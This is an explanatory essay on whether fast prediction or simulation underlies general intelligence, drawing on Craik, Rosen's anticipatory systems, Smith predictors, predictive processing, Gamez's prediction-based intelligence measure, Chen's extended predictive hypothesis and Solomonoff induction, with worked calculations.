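# Whether Fast Prediction or Simulation Is Central to General Intelligence

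## What does it mean to say that intelligence depends on fast prediction?

General intelligence is competence across a wide range of goals and environments, including ones the agent has never met. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve a goal, such as a person, a crow, a robot or a chess program. One family of theories explains general intelligence by the ability to predict events faster than they happen. For example, a cook takes the pan off the heat before the milk boils over because she can run through the next half-minute in her head in a second or two. These theories hold that an agent is generally intelligent because it can do the same for enough physical and biological processes. Rival theories emphasize search, learning or adapting to new situations, and treat prediction as one tool among several.

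Part of the disagreement is about what words mean, so the terms need to be defined before the claims can be assessed. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous", because researchers use the term for predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators.

### The basic terms

A *prediction* is any estimate of a future or unobserved state, however the agent arrives at it. "The bus will come at ten past" is a prediction whether it rests on a timetable, habit or a calculation about traffic. A *simulation* is a prediction that an agent makes by stepping a model through the intermediate states of a process. Picturing the bus at each stop along its route and adding up the minutes is simulation, but reading the timetable is not. *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* (Davis and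 Marcus, 2015) describes how a physics engine, the software that moves objects in video games, runs a simulation. The engine starts from a complete description of the scene at time T, applies an update rule to get a complete description at T + Δ, where Δ is a small step, and repeats the rule until it has the whole trajectory.

A *world model* is a learned or built-in estimate of how the environment changes, including in response to the agent's own actions. Someone who knows that the back door sticks in wet weather and that a shove will open it has a small part of a world model. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) represents a world model as a mapping from a state and an action to a probability distribution over next states. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns its observations and goal into an action. A driver who brakes at a red light without thinking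 is following a policy.

*Search* means generating several candidates and comparing them before choosing, as people do when they hold up three shirts to decide which to wear. *Planning* is search over actions, using a world model to predict their consequences, such as working out before leaving the house whether the ring road or the town centre will be quicker. The *horizon* is how far ahead a prediction or plan reaches.

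*Model-free* learning builds a policy or values directly from experience. Values are estimates of how much good will follow from a situation or an action. A child learns to ride a bicycle this way, by falling off, without knowing why leaning works. *Model-based* learning builds a world model and uses it to choose actions. For example, a newcomer who has learned the layout of a town can work out routes she has never walked. The lecture slides *Model-Based RL* (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward) roughly compare the policy to reflexes and habits, values to intuition, and the model to thinking.

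In the definition of general intelligence, *generality* means breadth. A cook who can make dinner in a stranger's kitchen has more of it than a machine that makes perfect omelettes and nothing else. In Zhu's formal version, the goal is to find the single policy with the highest expected reward, averaged over environments and tasks. Someone has to choose which environments to include in that average and how much weight to give each.

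### Speed, accuracy and acquisition

"Fast prediction" runs together three properties of a model that can vary separately.

"Fast" can refer to the speed at which the model runs. Engineers measure this by the *real-time factor*, which NVIDIA's robot simulator documentation, *ROS 2 Publish Real Time Factor (RTF)*, defines as simulated time elapsed divided by real time elapsed. At a factor of 60, the model simulates an hour of the process in a minute. Below 1, it runs slower than the process itself.

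Predictions also differ in accuracy and in how many kinds of situation they cover. A tide table, for example, is accurate but very narrow. Speed guarantees neither accuracy nor breadth. Davis and Marcus cite a test of seven physics engines, all of which gave obviously wrong answers to certain simple problems about solid objects. Wang and colleagues find a related problem in today's generative world models, which reproduce the visual patterns of their training data instead of calculating how a physical system evolves. Objects in them sometimes appear or vanish without cause. A predictor can also trade accuracy for speed by *coarse-graining*, which means replacing a detailed description with fewer, larger-scale variables that take less computation to predict. A weather forecaster, for example, tracks air pressure rather than individual molecules.

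The remaining property is how quickly the agent acquires the model. Two taxi drivers may know a city equally well even though one took six months to learn it and the other took ten years. More generally, *learning efficiency* is how much new skill an agent gains from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge.

Experiments often change several of these at once. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) compares two world models for planning the movements of robot arms. A model that predicts in an abstract internal code took 16 seconds to choose each action. Cosmos, which generates video, took 4 minutes, even though it compared only a tenth as many candidate actions in each round. At picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere, the faster model succeeded in 80% of trials and Cosmos in none. The cup stayed still while the computer planned, so the task didn't require quick reactions. The two models also differ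 in what they predict and in their training, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Four strengths of claim

The weakest version of the claim is that fast prediction helps, meaning that an agent given a faster model, with nothing else changed, will do better at some useful range of goals. Evidence against this would have to come from an experiment that sped up the model, held its accuracy and training fixed, and found no gain anywhere in that range, which hardly anyone expects.

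A stronger claim is that fast prediction is *necessary* for general intelligence. A single broadly competent agent that never runs a model ahead of events would disprove it, but it is hard to produce an example that everyone would accept. Zhu notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world. If every competent policy therefore counts as predicting, the claim is true by definition and can't be tested. To avoid this, its defenders have to say in advance what an agent without prediction would look like.

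Fast prediction might instead be *sufficient* for general intelligence, so that anything that predicts quickly, accurately and broadly enough is generally intelligent, whatever else it lacks. A superb predictor that gets nothing done would be evidence against this. A weather service's computer forecasts a storm before it arrives but does not act on the forecast, though a defender can fairly reply that weather is only one subject. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) favours predictive definitions but grants that they do not adequately explain how predictions connect with behaviour and benefit, and adds the ability to benefit as a separate ingredient. That looks like a concession that prediction alone is not sufficient.

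The strongest claim is *identity*, that general intelligence is the same thing as fast prediction. Either kind of counterexample above would refute it. Identity also requires the amount of intelligence to match the amount of fast prediction, so two agents with equally fast, accurate and broad predictions but unequal general competence would refute it too. In a comment that appears in the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies essay *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Matt Mahoney offered evolution, humanity and the internet as systems that exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power, and doubted that their intelligence has to do with prediction. The strength of this objection depends on whether one would call evolution intelligent.

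Each of the four claims can be made about prediction or about simulation, and the two versions differ greatly in how much they require. Making some predictions is an easy requirement to meet, but simple physics shows how demanding it is to require simulation faster than real time.

### The falling glass

A glass slides off a shelf one metre above the floor. Ignoring air resistance, it lands after √(2h/g) seconds, or about 0.45 seconds, where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. If moving a hand into place takes 0.2 seconds (an assumed round number), about 0.25 seconds remain for deciding where the hand should go.

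Now suppose the agent compares five possible grabs by simulating the full fall once for each, to see whether the hand meets the glass. Five falls of 0.45 seconds make 2.25 simulated seconds. The agent has 0.25 real seconds to run them, so its model needs a real-time factor of about 9. A model with a factor of exactly 1 would be too slow, because it would finish simulating the first fall just as the real glass hit the floor.

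In general, if N is the number of plans, H the horizon, F the real-time factor and T the time available for thinking, the agent can simulate all its plans in time only if

N × H / F ≤ T.

The formula assumes that the simulations run one after another. Five copies of the model running in parallel would each need a factor of only 1.8. The formula also treats N as fixed, which can understate the speed required. If the grab had two stages with five options at each, there would be 25 plans and the required factor would rise to 45. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially as the horizon lengthens, which *V-JEPA 2* describes as a basic obstacle to planning far ahead.

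Working systems can need thousands of passes through a model to make one plan. The planner in *Qantara* (2026) tries 300 candidates over 5 steps with 4 passes per step, which makes 6,000 passes for one round of refinement, and on one block-pushing task it runs 30 rounds per plan. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) reports that on an industrial robot system, going from 1 imagined future to 30 raised the success rate from 0.962 to 0.996, but also raised the time per step from 310 to 9,200 milliseconds. Its main tests used two imagined futures.

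Prediction speed matters little when the environment changes slowly. *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (2026) studies the scheduling of a mobile charger. In simulated runs, a decision was needed about every 400 seconds, and planning took about 42 seconds of computing, or 11% of the time available on average. Cutting the search to about 3 seconds produced no statistically detectable loss, though the comparison covered only ten scenarios. A faster model would have helped this planner little because it already had time to spare.

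### Two ways round the condition

An agent can catch the glass without simulating anything. With enough practice, a person develops a reflex, so that the sight of a glass at the edge of a shelf triggers a movement of the hand. In the terms above, this reflex is a policy, N is zero, and the inequality holds however slow the person's imagination is. On one cube-handling task in *Qantara*, a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour took 0.022 seconds per step, against 0.404 for planning, making it about 18 times faster. The comparison slightly favours the policy because the policy, unlike the planner, does not take the goal into account. An agent with a reflex has also done the work beforehand, through practice, and the reflex is suited to situations fairly like the ones it practised on.

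An agent can combine reflex and simulation. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) built agents for versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that keep running while the agent deliberates. A reflex policy picks a move for every frame in about two milliseconds, while a slower search runs in the background for up to four frames. The search simulates the moves the reflex policy is about to make, so that it plans from where the game will be when the search finishes. *JEV-Star* (2026) similarly combines a model that picks actions in the video game StarCraft II in about half a second with a language model that takes around 30 seconds to plan.

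A formula can predict very quickly without simulating anything. The expression √(2h/g) gives the time a dropped object takes to land in one line of arithmetic, with no intermediate positions, and it takes no longer to calculate for a fall of a hundred metres than for a fall of one. The real-time factor therefore has no role. Davis and Marcus point out that a formula and a physics engine can return identical answers, so only something like timing could reveal which one a person is using. They describe an experiment by Schwartz and Black in which people judged whether marks on a pair of gears would meet. People were expected to take longer the further the gears had to turn if they pictured the motion, but about the same time regardless if they compared distances along the rims. The data largely matched this expectation. Formulas have limits, though, since there is no simple one for a full glass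 that clips the edge of a table as it falls.

Machines can learn something like a formula for the outcome of a plan. In *Fast-JEPA*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a world model to predict where a whole sequence of actions will end, directly from the starting observation. An ordinary planner that compares N candidate plans in each of I rounds, over H steps, makes (NI + 1) × H calls to its world model. The Fast-JEPA planner makes H + NI calls, plus H calls to a second network that proposes actions. With 100 candidates, 10 rounds and 5 steps, that is 1,005 calls to the world model instead of 5,005. The number of candidates is no longer multiplied by the number of steps, because the planner scores each candidate without predicting its intermediate states.

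### The main positions

The psychologist Kenneth Craik and the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that an organism acts well because it has a model of the world that predicts events before they happen. Chen defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from the predictions. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects capable machines to plan with learned world models. François Chollet, who designed a well-known series of tests for AI systems, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chen also reviews Marcus Hutter's view, which equates intelligence with maximising some measure of utility by whatever means, and Robert Sternberg's, which ties it to adaptation to the environment. Those who stress search hold that competence comes from generating and comparing many candidates, with prediction as one way of scoring them. Those who stress model-free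 learning hold that enough experience can train a general policy without an explicit world model. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* treats mental simulation and pattern recognition as two major aspects of expertise, while Davis and Marcus conclude that simulation is at most a small part of a larger system of human physical reasoning.

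## Why would an agent need a model that runs faster than the world?

An engineer normally works out on paper whether a bridge will carry a train before building it. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that thinking in general works this way. A person translates an outside process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into an action or a claim about the world.

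Machines of Craik's day already did this for single problems. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, added up oscillations of different frequencies so that their sum rose and fell as the tide would. For Craik, a model only has to work in the same way as the process in the respects that matter at the moment, so it didn't matter that the predictor looked nothing like the sea. He suspected that the nervous system builds such models out of patterns of excitation. A creature that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arise.

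Craik listed speed as one advantage of models, along with cheapness and convenience. Shipbuilders tested a model of the liner Queen Mary in a tank because it cost less than a liner, and the saving would have been worthwhile even if the tests had been slow. Craik's argument is therefore mainly for trying things out in a model, whereas Robert Rosen made speed a requirement.

### Rosen's anticipatory system

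Poli's *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation* describes Rosen's scheme, which has three parts: a system S, a model M and a set of effectors E. For example, S could be a greenhouse on a winter night, M a program that simulates how it cools, and E a heater. M must run faster than S so that it can compute the 4 a.m. temperature while it is still 10 p.m.

The grower divides the states of the greenhouse into desirable and undesirable ones, say above and below 2°C. Thermometer readings reset M to the real temperature, and M then runs ahead of the greenhouse. The heater stays off as long as M stays in the desirable region. If M drops below 2°C, the greenhouse is due to do the same later, so the heater comes on while the air is still above 2°C.

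Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and that can change state now in accord with the model's predictions about a later time. Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, gives the usual formal version:

S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S\*(t + 1)).

In an anticipatory system, the next state depends on the present state and on S\*, the system's own prediction of its next state. That prediction exists in the present, so no cause runs backwards in time. This mattered to Rosen (2012), who wrote *Anticipatory Systems* in 1979, because scientists had routinely refused to study systems whose present seems to depend on their future. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, also holds that these systems do not violate causality.

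M also has to be right. Soto-Astorga and Letelier, in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, express this as a matching condition. Let ε be the encoding that turns a state of the world into a state of the model, T the change that the world undergoes over some period, and T̃ the corresponding change in the model. Then

ε(T(S)) = T̃(ε(S)).

Entering the temperature now and running the program through six simulated hours must give the same result as waiting six hours and entering the temperature then. The equation requires the model to be accurate, and Rosen separately requires that T̃ finish sooner than T.

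The scheme needs less speed than one might expect. Suppose the greenhouse will freeze in H hours and the heater needs A hours to take effect. A model with a real-time factor of F reaches the freeze after H/F hours, so the heater comes on in time only if

H − H/F ≥ A.

Suppose frost is six hours away and a grower's heater needs two hours to take effect. A model that runs 1.5 times as fast as the world gives a warning after four hours, which is just soon enough. At 60 times as fast, the warning comes after six minutes, and at 6,000 times, after about four seconds, so the last hundredfold increase in speed gives the grower less than six extra minutes. If the heater needs seven hours, no speed is enough, and the grower needs a forecast that reaches further ahead.

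Poli says the scheme can fail because of bad models, bad effectors or side effects. A model may leave out a relevant variable, use the wrong equations, or pair its states with the wrong states of S. Effectors may be too weak to steer S, or act on the wrong part of it. In her preface to Robert Rosen's book, his daughter Judith gives an example of a bad model in living things. Native plants in western New York start going dormant in August, in response to cues such as shortening days. Many of the "annuals" sold there are perennials from places without hard winters. They flower until the first freeze kills them because their inherited model doesn't include a hard winter, and running that model faster would not correct the omission.

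Rosen argued that side effects arise even when the model and the effectors are both perfect. "Perfect" here has to mean perfect for one purpose. Any one activity of the system S involves only some of its variables, and the model M needs to cover only those. But the dynamics of S link all its variables, so an effector that changes some of them changes others too. A heater that holds the temperature the grower wants also dries the air, and spider mites thrive in dry air. Adding humidity to the model would still leave something else missing, according to Poli, because no model captures all the ways in which a complex system can interact with others. Poli exempts simple systems, which a single model can cover completely. The problem should grow with generality, since an agent with many goals interferes with many more variables than a heater does.

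### When feedback arrives too late

Instead of M, the grower could use an ordinary thermostat, which waits for the temperature to fall and then turns on the heat. Correcting an action by its observed results is called feedback, and it works well if the results show up quickly.

A shower with ten seconds' worth of pipe between the tap and the head shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let x be the error in the tap setting, and suppose the bather turns the tap at a rate k times the error she feels. What she feels is the error from D seconds ago, so

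dx/dt = −k · x(t − D).

In the standard analysis of this equation, the temperature overshoots unless kD is at most 1/e, about 0.37, and the swings grow without limit once kD exceeds π/2. With a ten-second delay, she can correct at most about 4% of the felt error per second without overshooting, however quickly she can move her hands. Above about 16% per second, the water alternates between too hot and too cold, and each swing is larger than the last.

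In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith published a remedy, now called the Smith predictor. The controller runs two versions of a model of the process, one with the delay and one without. It adjusts the tap using the version without the delay, which immediately gives the temperature that the current setting will produce. The delayed version predicts what the sensor should read now, and the controller uses any difference from the actual reading as a correction. If the model is exact and nothing disturbs the water, the difference is zero and the controller can act as if the pipe had no length. The water still takes ten seconds to arrive, though, so if the boiler falters, the controller can't respond until the cooler water reaches the sensor. A wrong estimate of the delay can also make the temperature swing again.

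The Smith predictor estimates a process's output before the sensor reports it, though its model advances only one second per second, a real-time factor of 1. It can do this because the model uses the controller's command before the command's result reaches the sensor. So the best-known engineering case for prediction justifies running a model *ahead* of the sensor reports, but not *faster* than the process.

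Human movement has a similar problem. Signals from a stretched muscle take some tens of milliseconds to affect a movement, and visual corrections take roughly 100 to 200. A hand moving at two metres per second travels 20 to 40 centimetres during that visual delay, so each correction is based on where the hand used to be. Many researchers think the brain compensates with *forward models*, which use a copy of the motor command to estimate where the body will be, and what it will feel, before sensory feedback arrives. In 1993 Chris Miall, Daniel Wolpert and colleagues proposed that the cerebellum works as a Smith predictor, with one model of the limb and another of the delays. In 1998 Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Wolpert and Chris Frith found that the brain's touch areas respond less to a touch that people produce themselves than to the same touch from outside, which would also explain why it is hard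 to tickle yourself. The finding suggests that the brain predicts the results of its commands, but doesn't show that it uses those predictions to steer the hand.

Some movements are too fast for feedback to correct. In Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, the neurobiologist William Calvin argues that these *ballistic* movements, such as hammering and throwing, helped make human intelligence possible. Someone who lifts a cup that is lighter than she remembered can correct its path before it hits her nose, but feedback is largely useless in a movement that lasts less than an eighth of a second, so the brain has to plan the timing of dozens of muscles beforehand.

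Throwing also has a launch window, the range of release times that will still hit the target. Calvin calculates that doubling the distance makes this window eight times narrower, and that a reliable throw then needs 64 times as many neurons. The increase is eight squared because averaging over n neurons reduces timing error only by a factor of the square root of n, if their errors are independent.

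This is a good argument for planning in advance, but a weaker one for fast simulation. A hunter with a stationary target can spend several seconds preparing a throw that takes a fraction of a second. With practice, the throw can also become a reflex, like catching the falling glass, and need no simulation. The model's speed starts to matter when the target is moving and the hunter has little time to prepare.

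### When it pays to try things out in a model

An agent may also want a model because mistakes can do serious harm. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes creatures by how they test their behaviour. Darwinian creatures have behaviour fixed by their genes, and natural selection removes those with bad designs. Skinnerian creatures try actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards, which works as long as the first mistake isn't fatal. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of their environment. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Calvin quotes the same remark and thinks that safety is the main problem with inventing new behaviour, since even reversing the order of two familiar steps can be dangerous, as when someone leaps before looking.

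A small calculation shows when the inner test is worth the trouble. Suppose an agent faces N options, of which one works, and each failed attempt costs L. Trying them in random order leads to (N − 1)/2 failures on average. Now give the agent a model that costs m to run on each option and picks a wrong one with probability e. If the pick fails, the agent tries the rest at random, which makes N/2 failures in all. The expected cost with the model is Nm + eNL/2, against (N − 1)L/2 without it, so the model pays only if

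m < (L/2) × (e₀ − e),

where e₀ = (N − 1)/N is the error rate of a blind guess.

With five options and a model that is wrong a fifth of the time, running the model on every option is worthwhile only if the loss from each run is less than 30% of L, the loss from a failed attempt. Someone at a door with five similar keys, who loses two seconds on each wrong one, should therefore think for no more than 0.6 seconds per key, so she may as well just try them. If the options are five wild mushrooms, only one of them edible, L is her life. A blind pick has a four in five chance of killing her, and the model's pick has a one in five chance. She can't learn from a fatal mistake, so it is worth spending an hour with a field guide before she picks.

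A faster model lowers m, and a more accurate one lowers e. Once m is tiny compared with L, more speed gains almost nothing, but removing errors still helps. A model that picks no better than chance isn't worth running at any speed. Learning the model also takes time. If it takes time B and the agent uses the model for K such decisions, B/(KN) has to be added to m, so a model that takes years to learn and is needed only twice may never save as much time as it took to learn.

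Running ahead of the world helps an agent when results come late, or when failures do serious harm or can't be undone. It helps little when trials are easy and reversible and the results are immediate, as with keys and cups. A high real-time factor matters most when the agent has to compare many long plans in a short time, as with the falling glass.

### Anticipating without running a model

Some researchers deny that anticipation needs an internal model. The systems theorist Daniel Dubois distinguishes *weak* anticipation, which uses a model, from *strong* anticipation, which Poli summarizes as a coupling between the system and its environment. Catching a fly ball in baseball may be an example of the strong kind. An outfielder who runs so that the ball keeps rising at a steady rate in his view will arrive where it comes down, without estimating where that is.

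Nigel Stepp and Michael Turvey defended this idea in *On Strong Anticipation* (2010), using a result about coupled systems that the physicist Henning Voss had published ten years earlier. Let a leader x change according to dx/dt = f(x), and let a follower y change according to

dy/dt = f(y) + k[x(t) − y(t − τ)].

The follower compares the leader's present state with its own state τ seconds ago, and adjusts until the two agree. Then y(t − τ) = x(t), or equivalently y(t) = x(t + τ), so the follower is in the state the leader will reach τ seconds later. This works only for suitable values of k and fairly small values of τ. The follower moves at the same pace as the leader and doesn't get ahead by running through the future faster.

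Poli replies that both kinds of anticipation rest on models and differ in whether the system is aware of its model. Strong anticipation, he says, uses *implicit* models. The follower's equation partly supports him because it contains f, the leader's law of motion. But if every successful anticipation counts as proof of an implicit model, the theory becomes untestable in the same way as the claim that every competent policy contains one.

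Chrisley counts a state as an anticipation if it guides behaviour as anticipations do, for instance by making someone put out a hand where a ball is about to pass. Deciding to see a stone as an anticipatory system doesn't make it one. One could apply this test by cutting off the input. Without its leader, the follower carries on under f and stays roughly right for a while, so something in it functions as a model. An outfielder who had only the steady-rise rule would not know where to run if the lights went out, and calling his rule an implicit model explains nothing more about him.

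Soto-Astorga and Letelier take a middle position. They hold that an organism's model is its whole organisation, not an inner picture, though they keep Rosen's requirement that it be fast. They point out that signalling inside a cell takes milliseconds to seconds and gene regulation takes minutes, while the surroundings to which the organism is attuned change over minutes to hours or longer. But a system can react quickly without predicting anything. A fuse, for example, reacts in milliseconds. The matching condition must also hold, and the difference in timescales doesn't show that it does.

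### From control to generality

Suppose a household thermostat contains a program that predicts how the house will cool and warm overnight, and turns on the boiler at five so that the rooms are comfortable at seven. The thermostat contains a predictive model of its environment and changes state now because of a prediction about later, so it meets Rosen's definition. The prediction causes the switching, so the thermostat also passes Chrisley's test. The program can run thousands of times faster than the house heats and cools, but the thermostat can do nothing except control the heating.

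Soto-Astorga and Letelier would exclude the thermostat, because they also require the model to preserve some relevant property of the system it belongs to, such as its organisation. They argue that large language models don't qualify either and are merely reactive. They count bacteria as anticipatory, but bacteria cope with a narrow range of situations, while language models handle a very wide range of written tasks. If their classification is right, anticipation and breadth can each occur without the other, so this stricter test doesn't identify generality either.

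Like the weather service's computer, the thermostat predicts only one kind of process, so a defender of fast prediction can again require that a system predict more kinds. But then something other than speed has to explain how a system can do that. Craik suggested that a nervous system can because it models processes with combinations of excited cells. If someone models the whole numbers by piling up bricks, the pile soon falls over or the bricks run out. A nervous system escapes most such limits, so it can imitate far more processes than any other single device.

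Calvin suggests that the brain uses the same machinery to order many kinds of sequence, so when evolution improved throwing, it also improved language and planning. He cites Doreen Kimura's finding that stroke patients with language problems after damage to the left side of the brain also struggle with unfamiliar sequences of hand and arm movements. George Ojemann, who electrically stimulated patients' brains during surgery, found an area at the centre of the language region that handles sequences of both sounds and mouth movements. These results support some overlap between language and movement, but they don't show which came first, and a stroke can damage two separate neighbouring systems at once.

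The better argument for linking control to general intelligence is that an agent that has to succeed in a wide range of environments will meet some where feedback is late and some where the first mistake is fatal. If it can't predict outcomes before they happen, it will do badly there, unless evolution, practice elsewhere or a teacher has already given it the right policy. In situations that are new to everyone, it may have none of these. Prediction is therefore probably part of general competence, though how fast it needs to be varies a great deal from case to case.

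The prediction also has to come from a model that fits the new situation. Judith Rosen describes the human mind as a model-building tool that can find and correct its own errors within a lifetime, whereas other organisms may have to wait for evolution. The thermostat can't correct its model, so if its owner moves it from a stone cottage to a glass-walled flat, it will keep making predictions for the cottage, however fast its processor is.

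## Is intelligence the same thing as accurate prediction?

An agent can need predictions even if they aren't what makes it intelligent. In *On Intelligence* (2004), the engineer Jeff Hawkins made the stronger claim that prediction is the main function of the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, and the basis of intelligence. In his *memory-prediction* account, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and recalls the rest when it encounters the beginning, just as a listener who hears the first notes of a familiar song knows what comes next. If someone lowers the handle on a woman's front door by an inch while she is out, she notices as soon as her hand misses it, even though she wasn't thinking about the handle. Hawkins took such surprises as evidence that the brain constantly makes predictions.

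Hawkins also argued that the brain mostly remembers its answers instead of calculating them. A neuron takes about five milliseconds to fire and recover, and a person can recognise a cat in a photograph within half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. If he is right, most everyday prediction isn't simulation, and the real-time factor doesn't apply to it.

*Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, 2025) outlines *predictive processing*, a more detailed theory of the same kind. In this theory, each level of the brain sends predictions to the level below, and the lower level sends back only the errors, which reduces the information passed between levels. The brain gives more weight to errors in precise signals, so a driver in fog trusts her eyes less than usual. It can reduce an error by changing its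 model or by changing the world. For example, someone who expects hot coffee and finds it cold can revise her belief or reheat the coffee.

An agent that wanted only to avoid prediction errors could sit in a dark, silent room, where nothing surprising happens. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others reply that an animal expects to be fed and warm, so it would soon find the dark room surprising. But this reply accounts for the animal's goals by relabelling its needs as predictions.

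A lift is another example of the difference between prediction and control. Suppose it has ten buttons, all of which take it to the ground floor, and a passenger presses one at random. She can predict perfectly where the lift will go, but she has no control over it. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) would put the *forward* uncertainty, about where the lift goes given which button she pressed, at zero. The *backward* uncertainty, about which button she pressed given where the lift went, is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

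Tjøstheim and Stephens had earlier proposed that accurate prediction is a good approximation to intelligence, and that general intelligence comes from applying predictions in new contexts. A fox may know that the bins behind one restaurant are full on Friday nights. Another fox expects food wherever people gather in the evening. Coarse-graining makes the second fox's prediction less precise but useful in any town. The account doesn't require either fox to predict quickly, as long as the prediction comes before the food is gone.

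### Scoring predictions in a maze

In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Gamez proposes measuring intelligence by accurate prediction. He rejects measures based on rewards because people find beer and Netflix rewarding, and neither takes much intelligence. Rewards also depend on physical strength. If a strong agent and a weak one make equally good plans to move a heavy rock, only the strong one gets the reward.

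A dog smells things that a person can't, and a simple robot may sense only distances, so Gamez doesn't compare their predictions with one official description of the room. He compares each agent's predictions with its own later internal states. For a predicted probability distribution P and the actual distribution Q, he uses the Hellinger distance,

H(P, Q) = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²,

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for a complete mismatch. The agent earns 1 − H. If it predicts an 80% chance of an event whose true chance is 50%, it earns about 0.77.

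The score for one environment is

PI = (K/L) × Σ(1 − H),

where the sum covers every internal state, every time predicted and every situation that the agent can tell apart. K is the length of the predictions after compression and L their length before it, so an agent earns little for repetitive predictions. Across several environments, Gamez adds the scores and multiplies by the complexity of the environments taken together, divided by the sum of their separate complexities. For two identical mazes the sum doubles and the factor is about a half, so the agent gets no credit for solving the same maze twice. He calls the total *crystallized* intelligence and its rate of change *fluid* intelligence.

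Gamez's test agent moved through simulated mazes. It could sense the squares ahead, to its left and right, and beneath it, and it could turn or jump forward. It gave equal probability to every outcome of a move it hadn't tried. To find the true probabilities, the program switched off learning and had the agent try every move in every location. It then switched learning on and scored the agent's predictions as the agent explored. Gamez calls the experiments preliminary. They show that a computer can calculate both scores in real time for a small system, but not that the scores measure intelligence.

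Gamez's measure gives some odd scores. An agent that has mastered its mazes has a fluid intelligence of zero, because its crystallized score has stopped rising. Gamez himself points out that an agent could score points in every environment by filling its memory with counters and predicting that each will go up by one. An agent can also score by guessing. If it gives even chances to two outcomes when one is certain, it still gets 0.46. Scoring a brain also requires deciding whether its internal states are neurons, groups of neurons or something else.

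The formula also has no term for running time or for what the agent does with its predictions. Two agents that know the maze equally well get the same score, even if one walks to the reward and the other turns in circles.

### Umbrellas and olive presses

In one of Chen's examples, two people predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. In another, a student walking to school realises halfway there that she will be late, but that prediction alone doesn't explain why she starts to run. Chen therefore requires an intelligent agent to benefit from its predictions as well as make them, and calls this definition the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*.

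Its predictive half covers two kinds of prediction. *Spontaneous* prediction needs no outside trigger. The agent uses prior knowledge and reasoning to make a prediction and revises it as evidence comes in, as when someone plans a holiday. *Reactive* prediction starts from a stimulus and relies on fast pattern recognition, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. This is roughly the division between planning and reflexes, but a reflex need not include any estimate of where the truck will be. Counting reflexes as predictions therefore brings back the problem that every competent response might count as one.

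Chen calls the ability to benefit *gainability*. It consists of thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be, and he treats both as separate from prediction. Someone who can picture her own pen rolling off a table can picture a stranger's pen doing the same, so taking part in a scene doesn't make her better at predicting it. Thinking of something to do about the pen is a different skill. In another of his examples, two people make the same prediction of a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until prices fall, while the other has the better idea of reserving olive presses and renting them out at harvest time.

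The examples of the rock and the olive presses conflict only if one treats choosing an action and carrying it out as the same thing. Gamez is right that muscle shouldn't count as intelligence, and Chen is right that choosing well should. Chen reports that Tjøstheim and Stephens leave benefit out, largely because it depends on the observer's opinion, for example about whether licking a wound helps it heal. He answers that the ordinary concept of intelligence already depends on beliefs and desires. That seems fair, but anyone measuring intelligence this way then has to state whose benefit counts.

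This matters for Chen's conclusion that the AI agents businesses now use aren't intelligent, because they lack spontaneous prediction or gainability. He accepts that a person can be intelligent when she acts for her family's benefit rather than her own. A program that drafts several fixes for code, tests them and keeps the best one for its user seems to do something similar. Chen also describes learning efficiency as the rate at which predictions improve, but that doesn't address how actions are chosen.

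How much an agent benefits from its choices also depends partly on luck. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Players who say yes get the note, except at the thirteenth, when they are shot for saying yes. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and live. An intelligent agent therefore has to do well on average over many environments, and calculating that average requires giving each environment a weight.

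### Weighing every program

Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter point out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simpler rules into a theory of prediction.

Take every program p that a universal computer could run, and give it the weight 2^(−l(p)), where l(p) is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. For an observed sequence x, let M(x) be the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x. The probability that the next symbol is a is then

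M(xa) / M(x).

Suppose that only two programs fit the sequence 010101. One repeats "01" forever and is 10 bits long. The other prints 010101 and then only ones, and is 16 bits long. The shorter program has 64 times the weight, so the predictor gives a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the predictor rules out the shorter program.

For binary sequences, this predictor's expected squared errors over an infinite future sum to at most (ln 2 / 2) × K. K is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the process that generates the sequence, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the sum is at most about 350. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that the predictor also gives every finite string a probability above zero. However, no computer can calculate its predictions exactly, because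 no procedure can find the shortest program for every sequence.

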